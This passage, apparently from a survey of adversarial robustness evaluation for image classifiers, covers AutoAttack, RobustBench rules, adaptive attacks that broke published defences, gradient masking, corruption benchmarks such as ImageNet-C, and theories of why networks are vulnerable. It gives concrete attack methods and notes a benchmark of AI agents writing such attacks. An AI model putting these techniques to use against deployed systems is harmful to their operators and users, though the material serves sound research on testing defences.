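Many of the bad evaluations came from attacks with poorly chosen settings. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss based on logits, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest harmful change, aimed at the same nine classes.
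- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

The new loss, the difference of logits ratio, prevents a defence from hiding behind the size of its logits. For an image whose correct class has the logit $z_y$, it is

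$$\text{DLR} = \frac{b - z_y}{s_1 - s_3} ,$$

where $b$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2. The loss is −4/8, or −0.5. If a defence multiplies all its logits by 100, the loss is still −0.5, while the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The simple logit difference that Carlini and Wagner used would become 100 times larger, so extreme scaling could in principle cause problems for it too. Over the 43 hardened models on which Croce and Hein compared losses, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 49.46% with the logit difference and 48.53% with the ratio, against 54.00% with cross-entropy.

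Auto-PGD chooses its step size automatically, so the number of steps is the only free setting in the two Auto-PGD attacks. FAB and Square Attack have a few settings, but Croce and Hein found that fixed values work across models and datasets.

The four attacks fail on different models. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four published CIFAR-10 models under each attack. Each model is named after the lead author of the paper that introduced it. The budget was 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

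| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, 2019 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang, 2020 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao, 2020 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

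On the Carmon model, the white-box attacks roughly agreed and the black-box attack was weaker, as expected. The cross-entropy attack failed almost completely on the Atzmon and Pang models. A tester who relied on it would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy for the Pang model, when the true figure is zero. FAB didn't break any images on the Xiao model, where the black-box attack did best. The logit-ratio attack was the most reliable of the four, staying within 12 points of the best attack on every model.

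Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

Bunzel calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves, so a score doesn't depend on how well the developers attacked their own defence. A submission needs a public paper and the trained weights, which the developers can share privately. If they provide only their own AutoAttack result, the maintainers may list it temporarily, marked as unverified. If another attack gets a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a separate column.

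Croce and colleagues also automated the second sign on the checklist by making AutoAttack print a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. They added the warning because of the Xiao model, whose inventors had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it further, to 7.40%, so AutoAttack's estimate had also been too high.

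RobustBench does not accept three kinds of defence, because each can stop standard attacks without making the model more robust. The first is a classifier with zero gradients, for example because it rounds its input. The second is a classifier that behaves randomly. The third is a classifier that runs an optimisation for each image at test time, which makes backpropagation need far more computation or become impractical. The maintainers say they will relax these rules if someone develops a reliable standard test.

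Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because the same altered image may be misclassified on some runs but not on others. The tester has to decide how many misclassifications count as a successful attack. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to nine randomised cases. They averaged 20 gradients at each step and dropped FAB, because its examples lie so close to the boundary between classes that a small random variation can undo them. The measured accuracy was below the claim in all nine cases, and by more than ten points in seven. For one model, accuracy fell from a claimed 47.6% to 9.92%. This test can disprove a claim but not confirm one, since averaging gradients is not always enough to break a random defence.

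### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after that defence has been fully specified, using everything known about how it works. Almost no papers tested their defences this way in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, most of them already tested with adaptive attacks, and broke all thirteen using known techniques. The inventors of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply to the first message.

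Some of the original evaluations stopped the attack too early. One defence trained a group of networks to disagree with one another, and its original evaluation reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. That attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, which is barely enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of its allowed range. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three random starts. They then used an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it. Repeating this attack a few times brought accuracy to 0%.

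Other failures came from details of the code. A defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of 57% at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure is impossible, for the reason the invented table illustrates. A needless chain of logarithms and exponentials had inflated the results by making the gradients numerically unstable. The attackers removed it, changed the loss and targeted each wrong class from five random starts, which lowered accuracy to under 5%.

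The defence behind the Xiao model, called k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes in jumps that the gradient doesn't capture. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image. On one adversarially trained network with this defence, accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

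Sometimes an attack optimises the wrong objective. One defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the logits changed unusually. It reportedly caught 71.4% of them. PGD tends to produce images that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence, and minimum-distance attacks produce images abnormally close to the boundary, so the detector could recognise both. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its logits matched those of a real photograph from another class. They also averaged over the noise, and their attack fooled the classifier every time without ever triggering the detector.

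An attack can disprove a defence's claimed robustness without reducing accuracy to zero. Another defence blended each image with randomly chosen photographs before classification. Its original evaluation used an adaptive attack and reported about 57% accuracy on an already hardened network. Including the blending in the attack reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network had without the defence.

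Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen does not indicate what share of published defences would fail. But it does show that reviewers at leading conferences had accepted unreliable evaluations, even when the inventors had tried to attack their own defences.

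### Re-evaluations and automated testing since then

Recent work has found similar problems in methods that many researchers trusted, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several of these results. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy, can mask gradients at certain settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight between clean and robust accuracy. They detect the masking by measuring whether an attack has reached a point where following the gradient no longer improves it, and they reduce the masking by adding Gaussian noise during training. Because the problem depends on the settings, it does not discredit every TRADES model. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the original CIFAR-10 model only from the claimed 56.43% to 53.08%.

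The results for diffusion purification are worse. This defence adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. Its randomness and long chain of computations are both forms of gradient masking. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025, in work that includes the tool DiffBreak, that earlier evaluations had computed the gradients incorrectly and used too few random draws. With both errors corrected, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several purified copies. A separate project, DiffHammer, reached the same conclusion. Talluri suggests at least 50 random draws when testing such defences. His review is a single-author preprint and is not always accurate. For example, he writes that AutoAttack found overestimates of more than ten points "in most cases", but Croce and Hein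 found them in 13 of 49.

Other attacks have also competed with AutoAttack on the kinds of model it was designed for. Talluri cites one by Guo and colleagues that outperformed it on 16 of 20 models. Their attack addresses imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the others and pushes the attack in a poor direction. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compares AutoAttack with BETA, an attack developed from work that treats the attacker and defender as players with different objectives instead of one shared loss. BETA ran for 30 steps from one start, while AutoAttack used four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. An attack that needs little compute is useful for checking models during development, but a tester should still keep the lowest accuracy that any attack finds.

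Researchers have also tried to automate the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses AutoAttack's components as building blocks and searches for combinations that succeed in few steps. Talluri's software, AUTO-ART, includes more than 50 attacks and checks models for masking before running the attacks that need the most compute. He reports that 92% of the cases it flagged were real, but that figure doesn't show how many it missed. Its fast screening score ranks models much as AutoAttack does. The rank correlation is at least 0.81, so the two agree on the order of about nine in ten pairs of models. The score measures how well the network separates the classes internally and runs no attack, which makes it about 30 times faster but means it cannot replace a measured robust accuracy.

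Language models may eventually write adaptive attacks themselves. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues in which the best AI agent broke 75% of simplified, puzzle-like defences but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of those in real code.

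## Testing with random noise and common corruptions

A noise test measures corruption accuracy without using gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the result. Random noise rarely finds the worst permitted change, but the errors it causes can be used to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise

The basic test goes as follows:

1. Choose several noise strengths, each a standard deviation $\sigma$ on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.
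2. For every pixel value of every test image, draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add it.
3. Clip the values to the range from 0 to 1, keep the original label and run the classifier.
4. Compute the share of correct answers at each strength.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, and report the average and the spread.

At $\sigma = 0.1$, noise moves about a third of the pixel values by more than 25 of the 255 steps, over three times the standard L-infinity budget. With 10,000 test images, one pass gives the accuracy to within about half a percentage point. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) ran ten trials for each point on their curves in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

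Estimating the error rate on a single image takes many draws of noise. If the classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong, 1,000 copies will contain about ten errors. If 1,000 copies contain none, the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

High accuracy on clean images does not guarantee high accuracy on noisy ones. *PixelDefend* (2017) demonstrates this with a classifier that works like an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but returns a random label whenever a generative model assigns the image a low probability. Even slight random noise lowers the probability of nearly every image enough to trigger a random label. The classifier's calculated accuracy is 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on images with random changes of size 8 out of 255, while the ordinary network scored 92.0% and 87.3%, respectively.

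### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

To cover other kinds of degradation, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
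- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 altered copies of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C in the same way from the CIFAR-10 test images.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

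$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} .$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and a network can score above 100%. According to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), AlexNet's average error is 88.6% on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has corruption errors of 80% and 57%, respectively, so it misclassifies about 71% of the noisy images and 32% of the brightened ones. Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives more weight to the easier corruptions, so one percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE over one and a half times as much as one point on Gaussian noise.

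A network can lower its mCE just by making fewer mistakes on all images. The relative mCE therefore subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50's error on Gaussian noise is about 47 points above its clean error, while AlexNet's is about 45 points above, so ResNet-50 is slightly worse on this corruption by the relative measure.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
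| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The three other networks in the table, which combine more features in each layer, did better on both measures.

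For CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually average the results without dividing by AlexNet's errors, as *AugMix* (2019) does. An average can hide large differences between corruptions. An ordinary network that Ford and colleagues tested had about 95% clean accuracy and averaged 76.3% over the corruptions other than Gaussian noise, but its accuracy was 94.0% on brightness and 51.1% on glass blur. An early version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warns that results on 32 by 32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

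The benchmark is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar corruptions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on its 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to state it. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. But a training method can still fit the benchmark too closely. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) introduces ten new corruptions for each dataset. AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered copies of an image, had an average error of 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 16.0% on the new CIFAR-10 corruptions.

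The test also assumes that the original object is still recognisable in the corrupted image. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, point out that a tester cannot blame the model for an error if the alteration made the image's category unrecognisable, and that an alteration that is too weak makes the test trivial. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because corruption at that level often hides the object.

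ImageNet-C is now less useful for models trained on images collected from the web, because a high score may only mean that the model has seen similar corruptions before. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a very large collection of web images, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur and compression. Their replacement test uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph out of small unrelated pictures. Accuracy varied far more between models on this test than on older benchmarks. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory.

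### Compressed files and corruptions in memory

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 on noisy images and tested it on Gaussian noise at the highest severity. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory, without compression, but 10% on the released files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

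The file format can also change how two models compare. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception v3 alongside the noise-trained one:

| Test | Ordinary | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, in memory | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Gaussian noise, JPEG files | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Mildest contrast change, in memory | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Mildest contrast change, JPEG files | 62.5% | 63.9% |

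The Gaussian noise figures are averages over the five severities. Noise training appears to add 27 points on images corrupted in memory and fewer than four on the JPEG files. On mild contrast changes, the ordinary model does better than the noise-trained one on images corrupted in memory but worse on the files.

A tester should therefore state which version they used, compare results only within that version, and take AlexNet's errors from it too. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and reports a plain average error alongside the mCE. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files store the pixel values without compression.

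### Why random noise is a weak attack

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a clean score of 0.5, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift the score by about 0.96, while random signs typically shift it by about 0.017. The variances of independent shifts add, so the typical random shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The attacker's change is therefore $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as effective. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the ratio would be about 388.

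Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how far an image has to move in a random direction before the prediction changes. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, they proved that this distance is typically about $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the nearest error, because a random direction is almost parallel to the decision boundary and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each unit of movement goes towards it.

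They also studied an attacker who can combine $m$ random patterns freely but make no other changes. The smallest change that alters the predicted class is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as it would be without this restriction. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, it is only ten times as long, which may still be too small to see. In one demonstration, an invisible combination of shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" altered the predicted class.

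For neural networks, the proof also requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat, and the fewer patterns the attacker has, the flatter it must be. Fawzi and colleagues tested their formula on four networks, using 1,000 images each. The average distance was within 10% of the prediction in every case, even with $m$ at 1% of $d$. They did not test a single random direction, where the boundary must be flattest.

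A tester might hope to make up for the weakness of random noise with more samples. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that this is impractical when the boundary is flat. If the nearest error is at distance $\varepsilon$ and the tester samples points evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the image, the chance that one sample is an error is at most

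$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and a radius ten times the distance to the nearest error, the chance is about one in ten million. At twice the distance, it is below one in $10^{190}$.

Sutton and colleagues also tested networks they had trained to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack fooled them on about 90% of test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of the attack's length. At least one random change caused an error on 0.17% of the images when the limit was twice the attack's length, 2.6% at five times, and 41% at ten times. The attack fooled a pre-trained ImageNet network on 94% of images, but random changes up to ten times as long fooled it on only 2.5% of those.

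The 41% figure is far higher than the theorem predicts, since 2,000 draws, each with a one in ten million chance of error, would find an error on about one image in 5,000. Either the boundaries are curved or the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. An overestimate is plausible because the attack searched along only one direction. Either way, a noise test that finds no errors is very weak evidence that a classifier has no adversarial examples.

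### Predicting adversarial examples from errors in noise

When noise does cause errors, their frequency shows how close the nearest error is, at least for a linear classifier. Suppose the correct class has a score of $s$ and the weights have a Euclidean length of $\|w\|$. The nearest error is at an L2 distance of $d = s / \|w\|$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma \|w\|$. The classifier makes an error when the shift is below $-s$, so its error rate $\mu$ is

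$$\mu = \Phi\left(\frac{-s}{\sigma \|w\|}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{-d}{\sigma}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives the formula that Ford and colleagues use:

$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu) .$$

In their example, a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the copies of a CIFAR-10 image with Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is $2.33\sigma$, or about 0.23, from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is at distance $\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54, which is about 24 times as far. The ratio would be $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, if the boundary were $\sigma$ from the clean image, but it is further away because only 1% of the noisy copies cross it.

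The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, but it determines how far away the noisy copies are. With three inputs, they would be only about 0.17 away, so an error at a distance of 0.23 would not be surprising.

By the same formula, weak noise can produce very few errors even when one is close to the input. If the same tester used noise with $\sigma = 0.05$, the error rate would fall from 1% to about two in a million, although the nearest error would still be at a distance of 0.23. The linear classifier with 3,072 weights has its nearest error at about 0.90, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would practically never cause an error. Raising the error rate to 1% would take a $\sigma$ of about 0.39.

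### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

For classifiers that are not linear, Ford and colleagues use a theorem from geometry, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let $E$ be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let $\mu$ be the share of an image's noisy copies that fall in $E$. If $\mu$ is below one half, then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to } E \;\le\; -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu) .$$

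The right-hand side is the same as in the linear formula because a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, is the limiting case. Suppose $E$ is expanded to include every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an error. Among all sets that contain a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, a half-space gains the fewest copies when expanded this way. The expanded half-space contains a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma)$ of the copies, which reaches one half when $\varepsilon = -\sigma \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. Any other set that starts with the same share reaches one half at that distance or sooner.

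This proof applies to any classifier. If a classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of all the copies are within an L2 distance of 0.23 of an error. For the typical noisy copy to have no error within the standard L2 budget of 0.5, the error rate at this noise level must be below about three in ten million.

The theorem guarantees errors near noisy images, but not near the clean image. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary at distance 0.23 from a clean image, and someone corrects all its errors within a distance of 1 of that image. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the noisy copies all lie about 5.54 from the clean image, so the error rate in noise stays at 1%, even though the nearest error to the clean image is now at least four times further away. Whether noise errors predict adversarial examples near clean images therefore depends on the shape of the boundaries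 in trained networks, which only experiments can show.

### How closely trained networks follow the formula

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the error nearest to the clean image. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained normally and some with noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results were close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther from the clean images than predicted.

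Each point on their plot is a median over 50 images, which hides some variation between images. They also report results for a single ImageNet photograph of a panda. At $\sigma = 0.08$, the network classified 0.1% of the photograph's noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

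Ford and colleagues tested the isoperimetric bound separately by running 200 steps of PGD on 1,000 noisy copies of each image. For all five networks, the median distance to the nearest error PGD found was close to the theorem's limit. PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter. A network near the limit cannot move errors much further from noisy images unless it also makes fewer errors on them.

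Networks trained on noise still make many such errors. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network at $\sigma = 0.1$, and about 40% of test images had an error rate under noise of at least one in a thousand. If the linear formula held exactly, each of these images would have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.31, well inside the standard budget.

The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues is an exception. It resists L-infinity changes of 0.3, but Ford and colleagues found that it does worse than an ordinary network in most kinds of noise:

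| Test on MNIST | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, strength 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise limited to 100 main patterns in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random small shifts of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

They attribute this to thresholding, which works on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white. The network seems to have learned to threshold each pixel, which removes small changes but makes its decision boundaries far from flat. If the threshold were halfway between black and white, no change of 0.3 could push a fully black or white pixel across it, but Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ would do so for about one in twenty such pixels.

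### Noise as a check on defences

If most networks follow the formula, a defence that moves errors away from clean images should also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues applied this test to ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These included reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, several methods for removing noise, and random resizing and padding, the method that fell to 0% accuracy under EOT. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, while an ordinary network trained on noisy images did much better.

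Ford and colleagues argue that the defences' inventors could have discovered the masking themselves with this test. The test requires no adaptive attack and only a few passes through the test set, so they recommend reporting corruption accuracy along with robust accuracy for new defences.

The MNIST network would have failed this check even though it does resist small L-infinity changes, so failing is a reason to look for masked gradients but does not prove that a defence is useless. Passing is also weak evidence that a defence works, because it could remove Gaussian noise without removing an attacker's changes.

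## Explanations for the vulnerability

Researchers disagree about why training leaves errors so close to ordinary images. Attacks measure how vulnerable a classifier is, and the noise formula links an image's error rate to the distance of its nearest error, but neither explains the cause. The proposed causes are the network's design, the training data, and how the network stores what it has learned. Each explanation also has implications for which altered images are worth training on.

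### Excessive linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behavior of neural networks, which lets thousands of tiny pixel changes add up. Earlier researchers had speculated that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, which would make adversarial examples rare and scattered among correctly classified images. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit along its FGSM direction and recorded the logits. The logits changed almost linearly, and the network misclassified the digit over long, continuous ranges of perturbation size.

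Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer. If every network roughly resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce, different networks should make the same mistakes. They tested adversarial examples made for a maxout network on a softmax classifier, which is linear, and on a shallow RBF network, which is confident only about inputs close to a stored template. On examples that both the maxout network and the softmax classifier got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for the RBF network was 54.3%, while random choice among the nine wrong classes would give 11%. They attributed the RBF network's agreement to its being partly linear too, since it agreed with the softmax classifier about as often.

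The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. This fits the idea that less linear models resist attacks better, but the researchers could not train deeper versions that both resisted attacks and fitted the training data.

If this account is right, random noise should be poor training data. Its effects on a weighted sum mostly cancel, so most noisy copies are hardly more difficult to classify than the original. Two MNIST networks trained on random changes as large as the attacker was allowed to make still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. The account also implies that a purely linear model cannot benefit much from such training, because its output cannot stay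 constant around each training image and still separate the classes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the assumption that networks are locally linear. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each. Their algorithm finds every region that a straight line passes through. They applied it to a line from each test image to its misclassified FGSM version, and to a line of the same length in a random direction. If the linear explanation held exactly, the FGSM line would stay inside one region, but it crossed many, usually more than the random line did. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random line, and the middle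 half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the explanation does not require exact linearity, because a network with many small regions could still be nearly linear if their gradients were similar. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%.

That result is strong evidence that the first gradient does not describe the whole neighbourhood, but it does not show that FGSM works for some other reason. If the gradient kept its direction and grew to 3.5 times its size, the error would be 250%, and the attack would do more damage than the linear formula predicts. PGD's advantage over FGSM is better evidence that the gradient's direction also changes.

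In the same measurements, networks hardened with PGD or with DiffAI, a method that trains for provable robustness, crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in the image. Hardening therefore seems to make networks more linear, which complicates the description of vulnerable networks as "too linear". The result is still consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, in which the damage depends on the size of the weights, because a linear function with small weights is nearly flat.

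### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. They argued that images contain patterns that predict the class on clean images but that a small change can reverse, and that a network trained only for accuracy has no reason to ignore them. In their two-class framework, a feature is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is useful if the first expression below is positive on average over the data, and robustly useful if the second is positive as well:

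$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y f(x)\,\big] , \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on unmodified inputs, but small adversarial changes can make it misleading. Suppose one pixel value were always 0.51 in pictures of dogs and 0.49 in pictures of cats. A network could classify perfectly from that value alone, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could reverse the classification every time.

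To show that attacks exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Put the altered image, which still looks like a dog, into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

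The new network classified 63.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the target classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. A second version always relabelled a class as the next one in the list, so every dog got the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible shapes would give dogs that wrong label at test time too, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The adversarial changes must therefore contain information about the target class that also holds for real images.

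In a contrasting experiment, the researchers built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on this set, without adversarial examples, gave good accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

The online journal *Distill* published replies from several research groups. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the debate, even the initial sceptics could not refute the experimental argument, and they ended up replicating and extending the findings. Nakkiran's reply limits the claim by constructing adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features, so a network trained on them with their wrong labels does not learn to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes, but argue that useful non-robust features are enough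 to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

The mislabelling experiment shows that at least some adversarial changes carry predictive information, but not how much of a network's vulnerability they explain. If the vulnerability comes from fragile but predictive patterns, more images of the same kind should not help by themselves, because those patterns predict the class in the new images too. Altered copies help if they break the link between a pattern and the label. Random noise breaks it only for patterns that the noise drowns out, while adversarial examples target whichever patterns the network currently uses. Breaking the link should also lower clean accuracy, since the network stops using information that was useful on clean images.

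### How much of image space a class occupies

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9, including images that look like nothing to a person. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

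They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

The participation ratio measures roughly how many directions a set of images varies in. It is 20 if the variance is equal in 20 directions and zero in the rest. The ratio is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 images of one class, but it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a region spread so widely passes close to every image, including those of other classes.

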